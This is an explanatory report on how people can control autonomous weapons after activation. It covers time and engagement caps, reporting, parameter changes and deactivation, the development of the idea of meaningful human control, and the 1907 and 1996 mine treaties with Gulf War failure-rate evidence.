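# Human control over autonomous weapons after activation: time limits, reporting, changes to parameters and deactivation

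## What people can still control once an autonomous weapon is activated

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. It need not be new or sophisticated. A sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits the definition, and so does a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The wording follows the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update. Many states use nearly the same words, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict. A group of government experts in Geneva adopted a similar characterization in September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

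Much of the debate about these weapons concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase the advocacy group Article 36 proposed in 2013 for the idea that people must keep more than nominal control over the use of force. That idea is hard to apply after activation, because people then control only what the weapon's design, communications and speed allow. They may be able to call off a strike, narrow the mission or shut the weapon down, or they may have to wait until its battery runs out. It is an open question whether meaningful control requires the power to intervene, and whether that power is enough by itself. Limits set before activation might also provide meaningful control.

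### From planning to the end of the mission

Planning starts with a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, the profile might combine a shape, an infrared signature and a speed. Planners also set the mission parameters: the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, an engagement being one application of force against one target or group of targets. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (18 December 2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, lists the same four parameters as ways to keep a weapon's effects within what its users can anticipate and control. People therefore choose a category of target, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon finds individual members of it, as Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*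 (2026) describes.

Activation is the human act after which the weapon may select and engage targets by itself. It can happen separately from launch. For example, a crew can fly a drone by hand to the edge of the battlefield and activate it there by switching it to an autonomous attack mode. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC argues that an attack, in the legal sense, begins at activation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) took the same view in a joint report with the ICRC, arguing that anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger from then on, whether or not the sensors have found it yet. Some lawyers date the attack later, from the detection or selection of a target.

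The weapon then searches for targets. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar emissions, and a match with the target profile triggers an engagement. Without operator input, the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, can search for, detect, evaluate and track threats, fire at them, check whether the target is destroyed, and start again.

What people learn of this depends on the link, the communications channel that carries reports from the weapon and commands to it. A gun on a ship can be linked by cable to a console on board. A drone beyond the horizon usually relies on a radio signal, which an enemy can jam. The mission ends when somebody orders it to end, when a limit built into the weapon takes effect, or when fuel or ammunition runs out. A munition that dives onto its target ends its mission with its first engagement. A mine without a built-in limit has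 no end of mission and stays dangerous until something sets it off or somebody clears it.

When users activate an autonomous weapon, they know the category of target it will strike but, as SIPRI points out, not which specific target, or when or where. They learn these details later, if at all, which is the main reason control after activation matters. The ICRC reported in October 2025 that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with the notable exception of mines. It warned that swarms and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack) could erode this practice.

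### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often classify autonomous weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of search, decision and attack. With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that the person has selected. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon or can intervene after activation.

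In this report, a weapon is autonomous only if a person is on the loop or nobody is in it. A missile that homes in on a tank the gunner picked is not autonomous, no matter how well it steers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

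Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the entire mission cycle alone. Yet according to Just Security, the company's chief executive described in a 2023 interview an operator who makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts that person in the loop. A change of policy could move the same drone from one category to another without any change to the hardware.

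The loop vocabulary also doesn't specify how quickly an operator can stop a weapon. An operator is "on the loop" whether stopping it takes two seconds or a minute and a half. The Pentagon's definition is stricter because it requires an operator-supervised weapon to let operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether a weapon meets that standard depends on how fast it fires and how fast people can react, and the term "on the loop" specifies neither.

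### Four questions to ask of any weapon

Four questions get closer to what people can actually do:

1. How long does the weapon run after activation, and how many engagements can it make?
2. What does it report, to whom, and how fast?
3. Who can change its mission parameters?
4. Who can stop it, and how quickly?

How long a weapon operates and how many engagements it can make limit the total harm it can do. Duration also matters because users' knowledge of the circumstances becomes outdated. In the ICRC's view, users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, over the whole area and period of operation, and a larger area or longer period makes it more likely that circumstances will upset this judgement. The number of engagements must include all those that one decision makes possible. Restricting munitions to a single use is therefore a weaker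 limit than it sounds, because fifty activated together can make fifty engagements.

The timing of a report matters as much as its content. A report of a completed strike can help people prevent the next one, but they can prevent the strike itself if they learn of the target early enough. The American directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", which is useful, but a screen can show that a weapon is working properly while it approaches the wrong vehicle. It also matters who receives the report. If the operator sees the problem but only a commander elsewhere may order a halt, consulting the commander adds to the delay.

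Changing the parameters is the least discussed of these powers and perhaps the most double-edged, since a change can loosen the limits as easily as tighten them. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, since nobody chose those targets in their new positions. Anyone who widens the parameters so that the swarm can continue is in substance making a new decision to use force, which the assessment made at activation does not cover.

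Parameters may also change without action by an authorized person, and an enemy may be able to change them. The ICRC is concerned about weapons whose machine learning alters how they function after an attack has begun, and about hacking and spoofing, in which an enemy feeds the sensors false signals.

To stop an activated weapon, someone must have the legal authority to give the order, and the order must reach the weapon in time. The delay runs from the moment something goes wrong until the weapon stops, and most of it may pass before anyone sends the order.

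### Abort, deactivation, parameter change and self-acting limits

In everyday speech all of these are ways to "stop" a weapon, but a given weapon may allow some of them and not others.

An abort stops one engagement and leaves the weapon in service. It suits an isolated problem, such as a bus driving into the path of a strike on a tank. It does not correct a faulty target profile, so the weapon may select another wrong target when it resumes searching.

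Deactivation is a human command that ends the weapon's ability to engage anything. This stops the weapon from acting on the faulty profile, but a ship's crew may hesitate to deactivate a defensive gun because the ship then cannot use it against the next missile.

A parameter change lies between the two. Operators might remove one type of vehicle from the target list, or exclude part of the area because refugees have entered it, while the weapon carries on elsewhere. This requires more of the link and the software than a stop signal does, and more of the operator, who has to work out the new limits.

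Self-acting limits take effect without a command, for example by making the weapon destroy, neutralize or disable itself after a set time or number of engagements. They work even when the communications link is down or the operator is asleep or dead, and they work the same way whether or not the mission has gone well. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to let their users deactivate them in a timely way. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a backup that ends the weapon's autonomous functioning once it no longer serves its military purpose.

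Some designs combine these controls. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If it has no working link to the operator, it must terminate.

### How a cap on engagements compares with a stop command

A calculation shows how far limits set in advance can replace intervention. The example is this report's own, and its figures are hypothetical.

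Suppose a weapon begins to engage the wrong targets, one every 20 seconds. The operator needs 90 seconds from the first wrong engagement to notice it, decide to deactivate the weapon and transmit the command. Wrong engagements then occur at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. The one due at 100 seconds never happens. That makes five. In general:

unwanted engagements = the smaller of (a) the cap on engagements and (b) delay ÷ interval, rounded down, plus 1

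The "plus 1" is the engagement at time zero, which starts the clock. If planners had set a cap of two engagements, the weapon would have disabled itself after the second, and the operator's command would have arrived 70 seconds too late to make a difference.

| Interval between engagements | Delay before the stop takes effect | Cap | Unwanted engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 90 seconds | none | 5 |
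| 20 seconds | 90 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 35 seconds | none | 2 |
| 100 seconds | 90 seconds | none | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 10 minutes (link jammed) | none | 31 |
| 20 seconds | 10 minutes (link jammed) | 2 | 2 |

To match the cap of two engagements, the operator would have to cut the delay from 90 seconds to less than 40. An alert person watching one weapon might manage that, but someone watching a dozen is much less likely to. When the enemy jams the link, the cap clearly does better. If the only measure is the number of engagements, a limit set in advance can replace intervention and will often outperform it.

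Slowing the weapon down can also limit mistaken engagements. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which sets out an ICRC view, suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. In the example, an interval of 100 seconds between engagements would exceed the operator's 90-second delay, so the operator could stop the weapon after one mistaken engagement, even without a cap. But such a long interval would clearly make a gun less effective against several missiles at once.

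The calculation overstates the benefit of a cap in one respect, because it counts only unwanted engagements, while a real cap applies to all engagements. A weapon that has used its two engagements on legitimate targets must stop, even if a third legitimate target is in view. Commanders will therefore be tempted to set the cap high, which reduces the protection it provides. A cap also does not affect which targets the weapon strikes, so both permitted engagements may hit civilians.

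If the weapon reports its target before it engages, an operator can prevent every unwanted engagement, whereas a cap still allows at least one unless the weapon is not used at all. With a warning 100 seconds ahead and the same 90 seconds to react, the operator aborts the first wrong engagement with 10 seconds to spare, and no unwanted engagement occurs. This is the strongest practical reason to have a link to a human operator, and it depends entirely on early warning. If the weapon fires within a second or two of finding its target, the operator can only limit the damage.

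Limits set in advance are least able to replace judgement about events after activation. SIPRI mentions a house that stops being a military objective once enemy troops have left it, and civilians who move close to a target. Restricting the weapon to a short duration and a small area makes such changes less likely, but does not give anyone the means to respond when one happens. The ICRC therefore holds that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

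The importance of control after activation depends partly on when people must check targets, which is disputed. The ICRC reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can do so only before activation. Strict limits on target types, area, duration and number then matter most, because they make it feasible to forecast every possible strike. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, when that person or object is still unknown. On this view, some of the checking must happen after activation, by a person if there is a communication link and enough time, and otherwise by the machine.

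## How intervention became part of the test of meaningful human control

The first proposal for meaningful human control did not ask for a power to stop a weapon after activation. It appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper about British policy. The UK government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, its Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and a legal one if the system properly applied the law's principles. Article 36 wanted the government to spell out what human control consisted of, and offered three requirements:

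- **Information:** the people planning an attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason for attacking any particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- **Action:** a person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Users can meet the first two before the weapon begins its search, and accountability comes afterwards, but nothing on the list covers the time in between.

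Article 36 rejected the idea that settings chosen in advance are enough. Somebody sets some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, it argued, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It also tied control to individual attacks. One attack may involve several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. This limits how much a weapon may do before a person has to decide again, but doesn't give anyone the means to interrupt the weapon.

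In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked in *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. If they should control attacks, a commander who approves each one may have enough control without any stop command, provided the attacks stay small. It is harder to see how anyone could control the weapon itself without being able to call it back.

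### The demand for an abort and the case against it

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots, told a UN meeting in Geneva that there must be "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". ICRAC also wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, and time to deliberate. Together these demands come close to requiring continuous supervision.

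Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) thought this unrealistic in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They pointed out that nobody can abort the flight of a stone, and that commanders have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. They argued that if people have almost never had "meaningful control" in war, the term cannot help identify what is new about autonomy, and that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons they already use without controversy.

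Their own test focuses on the decision to use the weapon and the preparation behind it. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its operators, so that control is effective. A fire-and-forget missile can pass this test although nobody can recall it, because a trained operator understands how it will behave and what its limits are. A person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not pass, and neither would someone who pressed a stop button whenever a light came on.

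Horowitz and Scharre saw some value in the power to intervene, but they opposed making it a condition for every weapon. They counted real-time supervision, with the option of switching the system off, among the ways people controlled the defensive systems that at least 30 countries had at the time.

The argument from history is weaker for weapons that search for their targets. A stone reaches the place its thrower aimed at within seconds, so little can change on the way, and it can strike only once. An autonomous weapon may spend hours looking for a target that nobody has picked. Mines are a closer precedent, and states have regulated them since 1907. CNAS (2015) told delegates in Geneva that the primer's concepts were important for understanding human control over weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt meaningful human control as a standard.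 Still, the objection succeeds against ICRAC's wording, which would forbid both a weapon that runs for five minutes over an empty stretch of sea and one that roams for a day.

### Why Moyes added timely intervention

Article 36 (2016) put intervention on its own list in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes. He started from two premises. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. From there he arrived at four elements:

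1. Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
3. Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.
4. Accountability to a certain standard.

A companion briefing by Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, gave nearly the same list.

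Moyes worded the third element cautiously, writing that some capacity for timely intervention "may be necessary" for a system that may operate over a longer period, for example to stop it from operating independently. He reasoned that the commander's information goes out of date and the commander's intentions may change. A larger area and a longer duration therefore always mean less control in equally complex environments, but a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area on land.

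On this account, the ability to intervene compensates for long operation, so a weapon that runs only briefly may not need it. Moyes did not say how long a weapon could run before intervention became necessary. He said that the elements contribute cumulatively to control and that sufficiency is a separate question for each, so a good stop command would not make up for poor information at the start.

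Moyes also argued that the law requires human judgement over every attack, so a machine may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new judgement and has some way to act on it in time. This rule depends on what counts as one attack. Striking several fighting vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knows about might reasonably be a single attack. If the same vehicles are scattered over a much wider area, about which the commander knows less and less, at some point striking them is no longer a single attack. Moyes conceded that the law alone does not fix that point. He worried that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of an attack until one judgement covered a whole operation. A weapon could then nominally satisfy the 2013 demand for control over individual attacks, because its entire mission would count as one attack.

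### The damage done before people regain control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, set aside law and morality and described effective control as the ability to predict how the weapon will behave where it is used and to correct it when it does something its operators did not intend. Prediction will sometimes fail, especially with complex software. The risk then depends on what he called the damage potential, the harm the weapon could do before somebody corrects it or it stops by itself. This potential grows with the weapon's destructiveness, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach.

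Scharre compared four ways of attacking enemy radars, two of them using hypothetical drones. All four could use the same seeker, and he supposed that in each case it mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Wrong engagements before correction | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator launches it at a known or likely radar; it flies for about four and a half minutes | At most one per missile | Fire no more missiles |
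| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | At most one per munition | Launch no more, though recalling those in the air may be impossible |
| Semi-autonomous drone | It searches a wide area, then asks a person to approve each target | One stray missile | Refuse further approvals |
| Fully autonomous drone | It searches a wide area, perhaps for 8 to 24 hours, and attacks without approval | As many as it has missiles | Correct it before the next mission |

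The HARM and the Harpy each carry one warhead, and the operator may be unable to recall either. The Harpy is still riskier because it has far more time and space to encounter something its seeker misidentifies. This comparison corrects the weakness in the argument about the stone by showing that being unable to recall a weapon matters more the longer and farther it can search.

A means of intervention can also be useless in practice. A steering wheel in a self-driving car does little for an inattentive passenger at motorway speed in dense traffic, which Scharre called "the illusion of control". The same wheel does add safety in a slow car with an attentive driver. Even a good supervisor may notice a failure only after it has occurred, so Scharre described the human as a fail-safe who limits the damage but may not prevent the first mistake.

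He also asked what happens when many weapons share a flaw. Thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, but identical software probably will. If 40 drones have the same faulty target profile and each is capped at two engagements, the caps allow up to 80 wrong engagements. If the drones find their targets at different times, a single deactivation command sent to all of them after the first reports could prevent most of these. A cap on the whole group could be as effective, but the drones would have to count one another's engagements, which also requires communication. Caps on individual weapons are therefore a poorer substitute for intervention in a large fleet than for a single weapon.

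Scharre's measure is about safety and is not enough to determine whether control is meaningful. A weapon with one small warhead has little damage potential, but it may still kill someone no human decided to kill.

### Three kinds of limit, and which of them need a link

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) combined these ideas in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC. They sorted the available measures into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. The first two can work after activation without a link to the weapon, depending on how users apply them.

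| Kind of control | Examples | Does it need a link after activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon's parameters | Limits on target types, area, duration and effects; fail-safe mechanisms | No, if users set the limits beforehand and the weapon enforces them. Yes, if a person ends the mission or changes the limits remotely. |
| Environment | Places without civilians, exclusion zones, physical barriers, warnings | No, for the barriers and warnings. Yes, if people must redirect or stop the weapon when somebody gets past them. |
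| Human–machine interaction | Supervising, vetoing or overriding an engagement, aborting a task, deactivating the weapon | Yes, always. |

A time limit can be a control on the weapon's parameters, as when the weapon switches itself off after 20 minutes, or a control through human–machine interaction, as when the user switches it off from a distance. Boulanin and colleagues listed deactivation under both types of control.

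In their account, supervision requires a communications link that can carry raw sensor data, an interface that conveys the situation to the operator, and controls that act on the weapon. The delay between a decision and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes, and the longer it is, the less direct the control.

The three kinds of control can partly substitute for one another. When an enemy may jam the link, users have to rely more on narrow target types and fail-safe mechanisms. When missiles approach a ship too fast for people to follow, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to make up for weak supervision. But Boulanin and colleagues expected most situations to require all three.

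They made the need for intervention depend on the target. Against objects, supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if the other two kinds of control made it sufficiently certain that the weapon would not endanger civilians. Against people, they thought stronger human–machine interaction would likely be needed in all circumstances, possibly including direct remote control. A soldier can surrender a moment after the sensors have found a match, and even tight limits on area and duration cannot account for that. The type of target is a better criterion than duration alone, because a five-minute mission that is short for a weapon targeting radars is long for one targeting infantry.

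### Tracking, tracing and the stop button

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what sort of control makes people morally responsible for what a machine does. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognize an excellent reason to help but be unable to leave the house, in which case the mechanism does not respond to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

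**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is whether the system would detect children at the target if there were any, report none if there were none, and change its behaviour if the humans' reasons for attacking changed. A system can give correct answers without passing this test. In one well-known experiment, a program distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognized tanks in this way could do well in trials and still fail to track the relevant facts.

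**Tracing** means that at least one person in the chain of design and use properly understands the system and can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot who cannot override a collision-avoidance system in time may be responsible for not having checked it before the flight. If the pilot did everything required, the designers may be responsible.

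A stop button is therefore not sufficient for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that someone in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. The person may also lack the information, options or understanding to respond well. For example, even a perfectly reliable stop button does not help an operator whose screen does not show the target.

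The account also seems to imply that a stop button is not necessary. A munition could search an empty desert for ten minutes, reliably recognize enemy tanks, and disable itself if it detects anything else. A trained commander could understand it and accept responsibility for using it. Even if nobody could stop it, the munition would respond to the facts and to the commander's reasons, and the outcome could be traced back to a person.

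But suppose the two sides agree on a ceasefire four minutes after activation. The commander now has a decisive reason not to attack, but the tanks look exactly as they did before, and no sensor on the munition can detect that reason. Without a link, the attack goes ahead and tracking fails. The same would happen if friendly troops had just captured the tanks. Only people can detect some of the reasons that arise after activation, so a weapon can respond to those reasons only if people can reach it.

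This does not make a stop button necessary for every weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that, in practice, people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds to the world. A ceasefire is improbable within a given ten minutes, but much less so over ten hours or ten days. Their account is therefore close to Moyes's view that the case for intervention grows with the length of the mission, and it explains why. The button matters because it lets the system respond to new reasons, which it can do only if the person operating the button has those reasons and enough time to act on them.

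Some critics would require more than the ability to intervene. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro have held that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. On that view, failing to object to an attack does not count as deciding to make it. Others would require less, because they think that careful planning and the choice of suitable weapons can preserve control. A post that the ICRC (2018) published on its law and policy blog described lists of elements like Moyes's, which include timely intervention, as a useful general guide, but expressed doubt that they secure moral responsibility.

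A harder problem for the philosophical account is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or policy-makers. A weapon could then keep operating after an operator orders it to stop and still be under control, if its designers had good reasons for designing it that way. The definition does not settle whether that would be acceptable, because it leaves open which reasons are relevant, and the authors acknowledged that people may disagree about this. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to resolve an ambiguity in the framework to make it easier for designers to apply.

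Tracing also encourages people to look for control much earlier than activation. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points to the developers of a weapon and to the campaign planner who authorized its use in a region. These people shape what the weapon can do and may well share responsibility for it, but they cannot know what will happen on the day it is used. Boulanin and colleagues insisted that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. Article 36 (2019) had made a similar distinction in Geneva between "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, and "control in use".

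### From stopping the weapon to understanding it

By 2024 negotiators in Geneva were discussing a draft that treated deactivation by an operator and self-destruct mechanisms as ways to limit a weapon's duration, area and scale. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed both mechanisms but cautioned against their "being seen as a solution in themselves". Article 36 wanted a categorical ban on weapons that target people. Part of its objection, which an operator's ability to deactivate the weapon does not address, is that such weapons reduce people to objects for a sensor to detect.

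Article 36's early 2025 briefing, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, supported limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and rules against changes to a system without meaningful human control. It identified the lack of a clear requirement that users adequately understand the system and its potential effects in the context of use as one of the draft's two main shortcomings. The idea of an informed user had already appeared in 2013 and in Horowitz and Scharre's primer. It also matters for intervention, because operators who do not know what will trigger a weapon cannot tell when to stop it.

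Users can acquire this understanding before activation, but in Sari's view the law still requires a later check on the particular target the weapon selects.

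## Mines that must disarm themselves: the rules of 1907 and 1996

A contact mine at sea explodes when any hull touches it. Nobody checks the target at that moment, and the crew that laid the mine may be hundreds of miles away. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) traces the 1907 treaty on sea mines to the unrestricted use of these weapons in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The treaty required that, in certain circumstances, a mine become harmless without a command, but it did not ban contact mines or require a way to recall them.

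### One hour after control ends

In the preamble to the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), the parties admitted that they could not yet forbid contact mines, and set out to restrict them for the sake of peaceful shipping. Article 1 contains the self-acting limits:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
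- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The hour begins when control of the mine ends, which may be after the mine is laid. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) counts the hour from deployment, but that is not the treaty's wording. The convention does not define control, but presumably a crew that holds a drifting mine on a line still controls it, and the hour starts when they let go. In a current of two knots, the mine then travels about two nautical miles before it becomes harmless, so the time limit also limits the area of danger.

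An anchored mine that stays on its mooring has no fixed deadline for becoming harmless. States undertake only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stop keeping a minefield under surveillance, they must announce the danger zone to shipowners and, through diplomatic channels, to other governments, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". This lets them keep a minefield secret for as long as secrecy is useful. After the war, each state must remove its own mines and tell its former enemy where it anchored any off the enemy's coast.

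Anchored and drifting mines need different rules because only an anchored mine stays where it was laid. A warning can give its position. Nobody can mark a drifting mine on a chart, so a timer has to disarm it instead.

The convention was weak as a treaty. States whose mines could not yet disarm themselves only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules apply only if every belligerent is a party. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, found that the convention had never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure. Haines nevertheless concluded that it had influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

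The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), an unofficial restatement by legal and naval experts, extends the old rules to mines of every type. Belligerents may lay only mines that neutralize themselves when they come loose or control over them is otherwise lost. They may use free-floating mines only against military objectives, and the one-hour limit still applies. A torpedo must sink or otherwise become harmless after its run. Belligerents must also record where they have laid mines, which the 1907 text did not spell out.

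The manual requires belligerents to give notice when they lay armed mines, or arm mines already in place, unless those mines can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. A navy whose mines have sufficiently selective sensors may therefore lay them in secret. If the sensors turn out to be less selective than the navy believed, merchant crews will have had no warning to keep away.

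### Self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation

The rules for land mines are more exact. They are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which belongs to the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The United Nations counts 107 parties. The protocol excludes anti-ship mines, and it distinguishes three ways in which a mine can end its own working life:

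- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism, inside the mine or attached to it, destroys the mine.
- Self-neutralization: an automatic mechanism inside the mine makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
- Self-deactivation: the mine becomes inoperable because a component it needs, such as a battery, has run out for good.

Self-deactivation involves no human command, so it is an automatic limit rather than deactivation in the sense used so far. It makes a good back-up because the battery runs flat without a second mechanism having to work at the right moment.

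The protocol's Technical Annex limits the failure rates of anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by artillery, rocket or aircraft. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature, and the two features together must ensure that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

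If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 10 may still function after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them (99%) to meet the second limit, but if only 100 fail, disabling 90 (90%) is enough.

Under these limits, all 10,000 mines in the example may still be active for most of the first month, and the annex does not restrict how many people they may kill in that time. A mine with a flat battery no longer functions as a mine, but it still contains explosive. Up to 1,000 such mines could be left for somebody to clear.

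Under Article 5, anti-personnel mines that are not delivered remotely need not self-destruct or meet the failure rates if they are inside a marked area that soldiers monitor, a fence or something equivalent keeps civilians out, and the army clears the mines before it leaves. Mines that throw their fragments in a narrow arc may go without the fence and marking for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away. Article 5 thus lets armies choose between human supervision and automatic limits, and many later proposals for autonomous weapons resemble this arrangement.

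Supervision can fail as a substitute for a timer, because an army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to maintain the fence or clear the mines until it regains control. The force that takes the area must maintain the protections as far as it can, but it may not know where the mines are, so mines without timers may be left unsupervised.

The protocol sets no failure rate for remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles. It requires them to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that stops the mine from functioning once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that users cannot deactivate closely follows this wording, and the Geneva drafts also mention self-destruction.

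### What a clearance company found in Kuwait

The fullest evidence on fielded mines comes from the Gulf War of 1991, five years before states agreed on the protocol's rates. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in that war, nearly all dropped from aircraft. The soldiers or aircrew could set a mine's life to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A mine destroys itself after 80% to 100% of that time, so one set for 4 hours may go off as early as 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to destroy itself, its battery should be dead within 120 days.

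The Pentagon put the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism at one in 10,000. At that rate, there would have been about 12 duds in the whole war, but a company that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 duds.

| Source of the figure | Failures or duds | Per 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's stated rate | 0.01% | 1 |
| Duds reported in one Kuwaiti sector, as a share of all mines used | 1.7% | 168 |
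| US Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| US Army study of one anti-tank mine, 2000: short timer | over 7% | over 700 |
| The same study: long timer | over 10% | over 1,000 |
| Limit in the 1996 protocol for anti-personnel mines, after 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |

The Pentagon disputed the company's count. It suspected that the clearance teams had misidentified some objects, and one figure does look wrong, because the teams reported 746 duds of an artillery-delivered anti-tank mine of which American forces said they had fired only 432. The Pentagon also objected that the auditors' draft confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so exaggerated the failure rate. The auditors answered that the Pentagon had supplied no better data, and that the Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the operation and considered its records thorough. Excluding all 746 disputed mines still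 leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the number predicted for the entire war.

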